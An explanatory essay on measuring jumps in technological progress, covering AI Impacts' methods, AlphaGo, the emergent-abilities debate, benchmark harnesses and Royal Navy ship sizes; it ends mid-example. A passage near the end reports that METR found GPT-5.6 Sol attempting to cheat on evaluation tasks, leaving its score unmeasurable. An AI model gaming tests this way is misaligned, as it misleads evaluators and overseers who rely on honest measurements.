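# Measuring jumps in a technology's performance, and what the Go case shows about detecting them

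## What a discontinuity is and why Go became a test case

Most technologies improve along trends. Ships get longer, aircraft get faster, and chess programs win more games. Extending the trend line in best performance often predicts the next few years fairly well. A discontinuity, or jump, is a single advance that lands far above that line. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of historical technologies, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. The researchers studied these technologies because they wanted to know whether artificial intelligence will improve steadily or in jumps. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that the London company DeepMind revealed in January 2016, is a case from AI itself, and people still disagree about what it showed.

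### Jumps, slope changes and records

Suppose a hypothetical machine's score rises by two points a year, from 100 in 2000 to 110 in 2005 and 120 in 2010. In 2012 a new model scores 150. The old trend would have given 124 that year and would not have reached 150 until 2025, so the advance came thirteen years early. If later models score 154 in 2014 and 158 in 2016, progress has returned to two points a year from a higher base, which makes this a jump with no change of slope.

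Now suppose that the 2012 model scores only 130, the 2014 model 140 and the 2016 model 150. The rate has risen from two points a year to five and stays there, which is a slope change. No model scores far above the one before it, but the 2016 model is 18 points above the old line. A jump and a slope change can also happen together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British research aircraft, set an airspeed record that AI Impacts put 19 years ahead of trend. The average yearly gain in the record then rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

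Dating a change in slope can be difficult. The research group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans, and that trend has become steeper. One estimate in the online discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the change at a median of April 2024, with a range from the start of 2023 to May 2024. By that estimate, the trend steepened before the release of o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, so o1-preview came too late to be the cause, though it is an obvious candidate.

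The points on such graphs are usually records. A record series holds the best performance known at each date, so the invented series would leave out a machine that scored 115 in 2011. AI Impacts' researchers enter only what they are confident of, according to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. If sources give a figure as 10 to 12, they enter 10. If they know only that progress happened between 2010 and 2015, they enter it at 2015. Both rules are cautious, but the dating rule can make a gradual climb that nobody documented look like a sudden jump.

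AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It calls a jump robust only if a researcher judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the past trend. Without this judgement, many apparent jumps would only reflect bad guesses about a trend with few or scattered points. AI Impacts also excludes the first appearance of a thing. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the example of the number of Xootr scooters in the world, which went from zero to one on the first day of production and so, by this measure, made infinitely many years of progress at once.

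### Why forecasters of AI care

Just before the 2012 model, anyone extending the invented trend would have expected 150 points in 2025. In the slope-change case, someone who had seen the scores of 130 and 140 could have predicted in 2014 that the score would reach 150 in 2016. People can therefore anticipate fast progress if it is steady. They get much less warning of a jump, and any warning has to come from something other than the curve.

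The likelihood of a jump in AI progress affects what people should prepare for. AI Impacts connects a jump on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do the whole range of human intellectual work) with very sudden events, particularly one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else, or a single deployment on which everything depends. It thinks both outcomes arguably require a large jump. If a jump is likely, it also makes more sense to study how to prepare or "be warned" than to work out when present trends will reach human level.

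AI Impacts was not convinced that AI is more likely to jump than other technologies, for which it put the base rate of large jumps extremely low, but it left the question open. In discussing AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that plays several games and that it had not investigated, it said it would think jumps around AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial jump on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Strength at Go easily meets the requirement of earlier effort, since several teams had been competing at computer Go for years, but whether it jumped is still disputed.

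### Ranks, handicap stones and Elo ratings

Go is a board game for two players, who take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory and capture stones. The rules are short, but the number of possible games is enormous. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with about 35 and 80 in chess, according to DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016).

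Amateurs progress through kyu grades, which count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and then through dan grades, which count up from 1 to 7 (to 9 on some online servers). One grade is worth about one handicap stone, a free move for the weaker player at the start. A 3-dan amateur who gives a 1-dan two stones should win about half the games. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan, with steps of only a third of a stone or less, and a professional 2-dan is far stronger than an amateur 2-dan.

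On KGS, a large Go server, the older program GnuGo held a rank of 5 kyu, while Crazy Stone and Zen, the best commercial programs before AlphaGo, reached 6 dan, ten grades higher. According to the University of Alberta's *computer go* page, top professionals still beat the best programs of that time after giving them a three-stone handicap. *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* reports that Zen and Crazy Stone had beaten 9-dan professionals with handicaps of four or five stones. The gap between the best programs and top professionals was therefore somewhere around four stones.

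Handicap stones are intuitive but coarse. The Elo rating, which began in chess, is finer. It gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the expected score (the chance of winning, with a draw counting as half a win) is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With d = 0 this gives 50%, with 100 points 64%, with 200 points 76% and with 400 points about 91%. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 means odds of a hundred to one. Silver and colleagues equate 230 points, a 79% chance of winning, with roughly one amateur dan on KGS. (The formula in their methods section has the constant e where the 10 should stand. That version would give 64% for 230 points, so the figure of 79% only fits base 10.)

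Elo ratings are comparable only within the pool of players whose games produced them. Silver and colleagues fixed their scale by giving the professional Fan Hui his published rating of 2,908 and rating the programs relative to him. The European Go Federation spaces its amateur grades 100 points apart and uses a modified formula. Putting ratings from two such pools on one graph can accidentally create or hide a jump.

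### How AlphaGo works

A program could in principle play perfect Go by following every line of play to its end, but there are far too many lines. Programs therefore look at fewer moves and judge positions without exploring everything that could follow. From 2006, Monte Carlo tree search gave them a good way to do this. The program grows a tree of positions from the one on the board. In each simulation, it follows promising moves to the edge of the tree, finishes the game with quick, partly random moves (a rollout), and uses the result to update the average for each move along the path. Moves with good averages get more simulations. AlphaGo kept this method, and when the search ends, it plays the move that the search has visited most often.

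DeepMind added two neural networks that guide the search. The policy network takes a position and assigns a probability to every legal move, so the search spends its time on a few plausible ones. Silver and colleagues trained it on about 30 million positions from games by strong human players until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other groups. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. To train it, the team first improved a copy of the policy network by reinforcement learning, in which the copy played against earlier versions of itself and the training strengthened the choices that led to wins. The team then used this copy to generate about 30 million games and trained the value network on one position from each game, paired with the final result. During a match, AlphaGo scores a new position at the edge of the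 tree by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout.

The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original policy network, yet the full program played better with the original. This result could not have been predicted from the strength of the networks alone. Silver and colleagues presume that the original worked better because humans choose among a wider range of good moves, which gives the search more options to explore.

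### The matches

AlphaGo's first match against a professional was private. Fan Hui, a professional 2-dan and the reigning European champion, lost all five formal games at DeepMind's London office on 5–9 October 2015. He won two of five faster, informal games. The referee, Manning, recalls in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that DeepMind told him what the job was only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. The public learned of the match on 27 January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2016), announced the result in *AlphaGo*, along with the paper. AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, which Silver and colleagues say had been thought to be at least a decade away.

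In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a Korean 9-dan and one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one in Seoul. In January 2017 a new version played anonymously online under the name Master and won all 60 of its games against top professionals, according to the British Go Association's *AlphaGo* page. Later in 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's number one, by three games to none, and DeepMind retired it from competition.

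In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The program learned entirely from games against itself, and it used one network in place of two and no rollouts. The paper also gave details, which DeepMind had not published before, of the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. That version had larger networks than the one that beat Fan Hui, and its value network had learned from games played by the full AlphaGo program. Outsiders learned of these changes a year and a half after the Lee Sedol match.

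### What outsiders wanted to know

*AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page of working notes on researcher Issa Rice's wiki, Issawiki, starts with an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI to improve abruptly. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet "broke trends on Go performance". One can list all of its technical ancestors, but a graph of their Go strength would not show a smooth curve up to AlphaGo. Rice thinks the economist Robin Hanson would be unmoved by this argument because Go is a narrow task, while running a city or a country requires doing well at many tasks.

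Rice asks about the period before DeepMind had anything to show, starting with "was there a discontinuity in Go capability within deepmind itself?" Rice also wonders why people do not ask "how many attempts did deepmind make to hit upon the alphago architecture?" and, in particular, "how good was the second best attempt?" Rice conjectures that if DeepMind threw away many architectures, one would expect more continuous improvement from one attempt to the next. This is reasonable, since outsiders never saw how well the discarded designs played, but those designs would fill the gap only if some of them were stronger than earlier programs and weaker than AlphaGo.

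The notes also contain two broader questions. One is how many versions developers try for each AI system they release, especially when the release is a large step up. The other is whether Go programs would have jumped in performance if there had been money in improving them. Rice likens this to an experiment that AI Impacts had proposed: give modern hardware to someone who knows only what researchers knew about neural networks in the 1970s or 1980s, and see how much of today's performance that person can reproduce. According to the proposal, students with the right gaps in their education might be good subjects.

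Whether the public results of Go programs jumped is a separate question from whether performance jumped relative to the resources used. Ratings and match scores can answer the first question, which covers results from Crazy Stone and Zen to AlphaGo, announced in January 2016. For the second, a machine that scores 150 where its predecessor scored 120 may have cost fifty times as much, and it might fall exactly on the trend line in a graph of performance against spending. The AlphaGo that played Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, whereas Crazy Stone had 32 processors in DeepMind's own tournament.

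To tell whether performance jumped within DeepMind's internal series, one needs the strength of every version the company tried, in order, including the ones it dropped. If DeepMind released only the last result, outsiders would see a sudden jump whether progress inside the company had been steady or sudden.

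## Choosing what to measure and in which units

The invented machine that scored 150 in 2012 had only one score, but researchers can usually measure a real technology in several ways, and an advance may be a jump in one measure and ordinary progress in another. AI Impacts illustrates this with the cotton gin, a machine that removes the seeds from cotton. A better gin might raise the amount of cotton it can clean per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, the amount its users clean in a day, the amount each worker cleans in a day, or that last figure adjusted for the quality of the cotton and the workers. It might also change the cost of producing a dollar's worth of clean cotton, the number of injuries to workers, the number of gins in use, or the value of cotton. After choosing among these eight measures, a researcher still has to decide whose figures to accept.

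The choice of measure matters for Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, which AI Impacts estimates was 10 to 25 years ahead of trend in pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. AI Impacts tentatively doubts that the gin was a large jump in cost, though it may have been a moderate one. The difference between measures is much larger for nuclear weapons. They were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive but made no clear progress in cost-effectiveness, although the evidence on cost is weak. Both measures are reasonable, since energy per weight affects how much a single aircraft could destroy and cost-effectiveness affects how much destruction a government could afford.

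### Which metrics are worth testing

AI Impacts picked metrics that looked likely to contain a jump, had clear and easily available data, and would not jump for uninteresting reasons. The last condition rules out metrics constructed to contain a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries from one shop to one street over the period when a household there discovered how cheap the shop was. It also rules out metrics that nobody cares about (AI Impacts' example is the number of live fish in Times Square) and near-copies of metrics already known to have jumped. If explosive power per gram jumps, then explosive power per gram divided by the number of people needed to detonate the bomb will probably jump too, and including both would count one finding twice.

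A project looking for jumps can reasonably pick metrics that look likely to show them, but AI Impacts warns that this skews the collection towards jumps. Testing a particular claim needs a stricter rule, because someone who chooses among eight measures after seeing the results can probably find one that jumped. The safest choice is a measure that people were already trying to improve before the advance, which AI Impacts also asked for in its remarks on AlphaZero.

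### How pass/fail scoring changes a curve

Suppose four successive versions of a program get each step of a task right with probability 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98. If the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing the task is the per-step probability raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Version | One step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
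| 1 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.0000000002 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.13 |

Reliability per step improves by less with each version (10, 5 and 3 percentage points), while success on the ten-step task climbs by 24, 25 and 22 points. A tester with a hundred tasks of a hundred steps each would expect no successes from the first two versions, perhaps one from the third and about 13 from the fourth, and might conclude that the fourth had acquired a new ability. That change matters to a customer who needs all hundred steps done, but it does not show that anything in the program changed abruptly. Pass/fail scoring can also hide a jump. A program whose reliability per step jumped from 0.50 to 0.80 would still fail practically every hundred-step task.

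*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes in general terms how a threshold can make gradual improvement look like a jump. A model has a continuous score, but testers report only the probability that the score exceeds the benchmark's threshold. If the model's scores lie close together, that probability goes from near zero to near one as they pass the threshold, however slowly they are rising.

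### Are emergent abilities a mirage?

This effect is central to a dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many such abilities appear because of the metric researchers choose.

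Their argument starts from a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a few digits). Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Suppose that a model with N parameters has a loss of (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative. The probability of one correct token is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the probability that all L tokens of an answer are correct is roughly

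accuracy(N) ≈ [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L

This is the ten-step calculation with L tokens in place of ten steps. The expected number of wrong tokens is about L × (1 − exp(−(N/c)^α)), which changes much more gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not independent, but the formula produces curves that look like the published ones.

They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose available models had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two two-digit numbers and add two four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer counted, performance on answers of four or five digits rose suddenly with model size. The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test questions and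 found that even the smaller models did better than chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had claimed there appeared under just two metrics. Exact string match credits only a perfect answer, and multiple choice grade credits a question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. The 92% is the share of claims that relied on all-or-nothing scoring, not the share of jumps shown to vanish under another metric. Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore only models whose outputs were public. For one of these, Google's LaMDA family, the sudden rises disappeared when they replaced multiple choice grade with the Brier score. That score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also induced apparent jumps in image-recognition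 networks by giving credit only when a network got several images in a row right.

Some of the claims could also be due to chance. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, there are some 88,000 combinations to search (the paper puts the total at around a million), and a few will show a sudden rise by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and allowed that language models may still have real emergent ones.

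Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is out by 7,000. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues drew some of their accuracy curves on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% can look gentle. Both objections are fair. Their third, that Schaeffer and colleagues set too high a threshold for a sudden rise in the BIG-Bench analysis, is less convincing. Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total rise in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes and, by Berti and colleagues' account, required a ratio above 100. Berti and colleagues would accept ratios from 20, but their own example of a sudden rise, four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, has a ratio of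 only 8.5 and would fail either test.

Large gaps in size between models make it harder to tell whether performance jumped. Berti and colleagues cite a result from Ganguli and colleagues (2022) that accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and errors in them were independent, the accuracy per digit would be about 22%, 43% and 93%. Model size doubles nearly four times between the second and third models, and accuracy per digit rises more slowly per doubling there than between the first and second, so this rough calculation shows no acceleration.

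Other replies tested continuous metrics directly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them throughout training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, one English and one Chinese. Accuracy stayed at chance level until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. The probability the models assigned to the correct option began to rise at the same threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation. However, accuracy rose gradually, which is closer to a change in slope than to a jump.

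In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition hundreds of times from different random starting points. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters: some models could add numbers longer than those in their training data, and the rest did badly. The clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. They found a similar split when they reset the last layers of a half-billion-parameter language model and retrained it 80 times. Yet the share of successful addition runs rose gradually with model size. Developers usually train one model per size, so a published curve can jump because the smaller model happened to fail and the larger one happened to succeed.

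Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed individual models through training, using five sizes of Pythia, an open family of language models, with ten seeds each. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then rose sharply between one saved version of a model and the next. The researchers copied a handful of attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, from the later version into the earlier one. The earlier version could then do the task too. This is good evidence that something inside the model really had changed abruptly.

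According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed thousands of models on a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is compatible with the Pythia result, because averaging many models that each change suddenly at different points gives a gradual curve. The mirage argument therefore explains GPT-3's arithmetic well, but not every sudden rise. All these experiments plot performance against model size, loss or training time. A sudden rise on such a graph is a jump in the technology's history only if it also puts the record years ahead of its earlier trend.

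### Error rates, Elo and ceilings

Researchers who agree on a continuous metric can still disagree about the scale. AlexNet, a neural network, won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. The best program in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, and every entry in 2011 got at least 25% wrong. AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* calculates that AlexNet arrived 3 years early when measured by the error rate, 4 years early by the logarithm of the error rate and 6 years early by its inverse.

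The answers differ because the scales give different weight to the same improvement. Cutting errors from 50% to 25% is a gain of 25 points in raw error, while cutting them from 2% to 1% is a gain of one point. On a logarithmic scale the two gains are equal, because each halves the error. On the inverse scale, the first moves from 2 to 4 and the second from 50 to 100, so late improvements count for much more. AI Impacts prefers the logarithm or the inverse because it expects that getting from 50% to 49% is easier than getting from 2% to 1%. Here the choice of scale doubles the estimate but doesn't change the verdict, since all three figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires. Although the scales agree, the data are thin, because the contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, which is too short to show the shape of the earlier trend.

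Ratings raise a similar problem. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, the computer scientist Edward Felten responds to objections to his graph of computer chess, which showed Elo ratings rising in a nearly straight line for decades. Some readers said that a straight line in Elo is really exponential improvement in quality. Felten shows that exponentiating each Elo rating produces a new rating, which he calls ExpElo, where the ratio between two players' ratings predicts the result, rather than the difference. Both scales put players in the same order and predict the same scores. But chess programs historically gained about 50 Elo points a year, which appears as a straight line in Elo and as a curve that grows by a third every year in ExpElo.

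Felten prefers Elo because chess officials adopted it long before anyone was arguing about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sets its skill classes at 200-point intervals on the Elo scale. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that game results only establish who is better than whom, so any numerical scale is arbitrary. Felten agreed that this was arguably true for chess, but thought the error rate was a clear natural measure for image recognition. The AlexNet calculation shows that using an error rate still leaves choices to make.

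Switching from Elo to ExpElo doesn't change the size of a jump in years of progress, as long as the researcher also switches from a linear trend to an exponential one. If Elo had been rising by 50 points a year, a sudden gain of 500 points is ten years of progress. The same gain multiplies ExpElo by about 18, which is also ten years of progress at the earlier growth rate of a third a year. A researcher who instead extended the last year's gain in ExpElo in a straight line would get about 67 years.

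Changing the scale does not remove the ceiling that perfect play sets on chess performance. Felten cites research by Ken Regan that puts perfect play at around 3,600 Elo points. Felten put Stockfish, then the best program on his graph, at about 3,400 and AlphaZero at perhaps 3,500. From 3,500, the largest possible advance is 100 points, or two years of progress at the old rate, so even a perfect program could not register as a ten-year jump. The same advance on the ExpElo scale multiplies the rating by about 1.8, which also represents two years of progress. The estimate of the ceiling is uncertain, and one of Felten's readers, an experienced correspondence player, thought AlphaZero's results had already refuted the idea that programs were close to it.

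### When the scoring rule changes

The same system can also get very different results on the same benchmark depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns to handle unfamiliar game-like environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work. The higher score also cost less to obtain, at $19,000 against $26,000.

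Many reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a correction of the outlet's own coverage, explains that Sol had used the Standard harness. The proper comparison is therefore 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a huge difference. Whether it was a jump depends on the best score by any developer's model with the same harness before Astra, and on how fast that record had been rising. The 99.9% is a legitimate result for someone who will use Astra with OpenAI's memory features, but it belongs in a separate series, where the next model can improve the score by at most 0.1 percentage points.

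Scoring rules can matter even more when a model cheats. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon, its measure of task length, for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting attempts at cheating as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but this left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

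The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings that comes entirely from treating the same attempts differently. At 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would look like an enormous jump. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, so Sol's place in the record series is unknown.

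### Checks before fitting a trend

These checks will catch most of the problems before anyone draws a trend line:

- People cared about the metric before the advance. A developer's earlier targets or an established contest are good evidence of this.
- Every system faced the same test under the same rules, including the harness and the treatment of cheating. If the rules changed, someone needs to rescore the older systems or start a new series.
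- The best earlier score left room for at least ten more years of progress at the old rate. Otherwise the metric could not have shown even a moderate jump.
- The verdict is the same in two units that a researcher could have defended before seeing the result. For a pass/fail test, one of the two should give partial credit.

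## Computing the size of a jump in years

Once a researcher has chosen a metric and its unit, they can calculate how many years early an advance came with a few lines of arithmetic. The hard part is deciding which earlier records to use and what curve to draw through them, which can change the answer from a few years to several centuries.

### The procedure

AI Impacts goes through the following steps for each record in a series.

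1. Decide whether the record is eligible. It needs at least two earlier records, since otherwise there is no trend to compare it with. AI Impacts also excludes a record if its value is too ambiguous or if earlier data are probably missing. An excluded record can still help to establish the trend for later ones.
2. Choose the shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts assumes a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly follow something else. It treats a trend that does not curve upwards as linear and leans towards exponential in ambiguous cases.
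3. Choose the window, meaning the year in which the trend starts. If progress was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then became steep, a researcher judging a record from 1992 might start in 1967.
4. Calculate the average rate of progress between the first record in the window and the last record before the new one.
5. Divide the new record's gain over the last record by this rate.
6. Subtract the years that passed between the last record and the new one.

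For a linear trend, this gives

rate = (m₁ − m₀) / (t₁ − t₀)

jump = (m₂ − m₁) / rate − (t₂ − t₁)

where m₀ is the first record in the window, m₁ the last record before the new one, m₂ the new record, and t₀, t₁ and t₂ their years. For an exponential trend, the researcher replaces each m with its logarithm.

In AI Impacts' example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had averaged two units a year. A new development reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate, and subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years. Without the subtraction, the jump would reach the 100-year threshold and count as large instead of moderate.

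Researchers reassess the trend at every record, so they need a rule for what to do when progress speeds up. AI Impacts does not assume a faster trend after a single jump, but after two in a row it starts a new, faster trend at the third point. In its altitude series, for example, the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun, was 227 years ahead of trend in 1918, and the V-2 rocket was 120 years ahead in 1942. In 1944 another V-2 raised the record by about 90 kilometres, more than twice the gain of 1942, but it was only 11 years ahead because the trend was by then much steeper.

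If the trend is not updated until a second jump occurs, one change of slope can count as two jumps, because the second record is still compared with the old, slow rate. The Egyptian pyramids may be such a case. The Pyramid of Djoser and the Meidum Pyramid, built about forty years apart, were each more than a thousand years ahead of the earlier trend. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, accepts only the first jump as robust, because it was unclear how the trend should continue after Djoser.

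### How the shape of the trend changes the answer

Suppose a technology's record was 100 in year 0, 200 in year 10 and 400 in year 11. On a linear trend, the record had been rising by 10 a year, so the last gain equals 20 years of progress. It took one year, so the jump is 19 years, which counts as moderate. On an exponential trend, the record had been doubling every ten years, so the last gain equals ten years of progress and the jump is 9 years, which is below the threshold. Both curves pass exactly through the two earlier points, so the data can't be used to determine which trend is right.

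Over the same window, a linear trend always gives a larger jump than an exponential trend if the metric is rising, and a smaller one if it is falling. Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, an independent study, measured the time people needed to travel around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 cut the record by 31 hours. The record had been falling by 6.1 hours a year, so on a linear trend he was about a year early. On an exponential trend, fitted to the logarithm of the time, he was 27.5 years early. The exponential trend is the better choice here because the linear trend would eventually give negative journey times.

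Sometimes the shape of a trend becomes clear only later. *description vs simulated prediction*, a note from AI Impacts' project, gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. At the time, steamship progress could have been linear or exponential. Later crossings showed that it was linear, and at that rate steamships would have needed 500 years to match the aeroplane. A forecaster at the time who thought the trend was exponential would have been wrong by much less than 500 years.

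The later crossings improve a description of what happened, but researchers shouldn't use them to test whether people could have predicted it. The note favours description for now, partly because it doesn't require guessing what an imaginary forecaster would have thought.

### Royal Navy ships

The shape of the trend matters most for ship size. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* follows the Royal Navy's first-rate ships of the line, its largest battleships, from 1637 to 1876. It measures them by builder's old measurement, an estimate of cargo capacity based on length and width. With a linear trend up to 1804 and an exponential one afterwards, eleven ships were at least ten years ahead of the trend. The biggest jump was 77 years, by the iron-hulled Warrior in 1860. Measuring the ships by weight instead gives six jumps and still puts Warrior 59 years ahead, so the choice of unit does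 not explain its jump.

Some of the other jumps were small in everyday terms. Hibernia, in 1804, measured 2,530 tons, only 8% more than Ville de Paris in 1795. But the record had grown by just over 5 tons a year since 1637, so the extra 179 tons equalled 34 years of progress. Subtracting the nine years between the ships gives a jump of 25 years. AI Impacts found no dramatically new technology in Hibernia, and a shipbuilder hardly needs such technology to get ten years ahead of a trend this slow.

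All these jumps disappear if the trend is a hyperbola. A linear trend adds the same number of tons each year and an exponential trend adds the same percentage, whereas on a hyperbola the percentage itself keeps rising. AI Impacts found that this formula fits the Navy's records well:

tonnage = (1 / (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants. Under this formula, one divided by the cube of the tonnage falls linearly over time, so a researcher can convert every record to that quantity and use the linear method. With this method, none of the Navy's ships comes more than ten years early.

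However, the straight line reaches zero in about 1869, when the formula gives infinitely large ships. No ship can be early by more than the time remaining until then, so after 1859 no ship of any size could have been a ten-year jump. The result is informative about Queen (1839) and Duke of Wellington (1852), each 41 years early on the exponential trend, because the hyperbola allowed jumps of up to about 30 and 17 years respectively. It is not informative about Warrior, which was nine years early when the most possible was about nine.

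AI Impacts does not know why ship size would follow a hyperbola, and the Navy must have departed from the curve soon afterwards. The fit is still a reasonable argument that ships were growing at an accelerating rate and that several of the earlier jumps come from drawing the wrong curve. But a researcher who can try any formula can usually find one that bends up towards the new point, so AI Impacts has a good reason for generally not searching for better-fitting curves.

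### Bounding the Great Eastern's jump

The Great Eastern, a passenger ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, measured 22,990 tons at its launch in 1858 and was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. AI Impacts had no long record series for ships in general, so it used the Navy's ships to set an upper limit on how fast the overall record could have been growing.

The largest ship in the world can never be smaller than the largest ship in the Royal Navy. In 1855 the world's largest ship, the passenger steamer Persia, was only about 4% larger than the Navy's biggest ship of the line, so the world record cannot have risen much faster on average than the Navy's before then. If it rose more slowly, the Great Eastern's jump was bigger than the Navy's trend implies. The Navy's trend therefore gives close to a minimum for the size of the jump, provided that nobody built a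 much larger ship between 1855 and 1858, and AI Impacts knows of none.

The Navy's record grew from 1,522 tons in 1637 to 3,853 tons in 1855, or about 0.43% a year. Growing from 3,853 to 22,990 tons at that rate would take 419 years, or 416 after subtracting the three years that passed. AI Impacts gets 407 years by weight. The 4% makes little difference. If the overall record had started level with the Navy's in 1637 and finished 4% above it in 1855, the jump by weight would still be about 381 years.

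AI Impacts calculated the 416-year and 11-year figures in the table below. The others come from applying the same method to its tonnage records.

| Trend before 1858 | First year of the window | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1637 | 1,787 |
| Exponential | 1637 | 416 |
| Exponential | 1804 | 214 |
| Exponential | 1839 | 129 |
| Hyperbolic | 1637 | 11 |

The later windows give smaller jumps because ships were growing faster by then, but every linear and exponential version gives more than a century. The hyperbola gives 11 years because only 11 years remained before 1869. If shipbuilders had been following that curve, they would soon have outdone the Great Eastern. But Grace observes that they apparently took about forty years to build anything larger on many measures. This counts heavily against using the hyperbola to dismiss the jump.

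Sempere puts the size of the same jump at 41 years, because the first ship to exceed the Great Eastern's length appeared in 1899. This figure measures how long other shipbuilders took to catch up after 1858, whereas the 416-year figure is based on the pace of progress before 1858. The time to catch up also depends on demand. The Great Eastern ran at a loss for years, which probably gave other companies little reason to build a rival.

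### How minor records and the window change the answer

Even when people agree on the shape of the trend, small changes in the data can alter the result. Suppose a machine's record was 1,000 in 2000 and 1,400 in 2010, and a new model scores 1,900 in 2015. The record had risen by 40 a year, so the gain of 500 equals 12.5 years of progress. Subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 7.5 years, which is too small to count.

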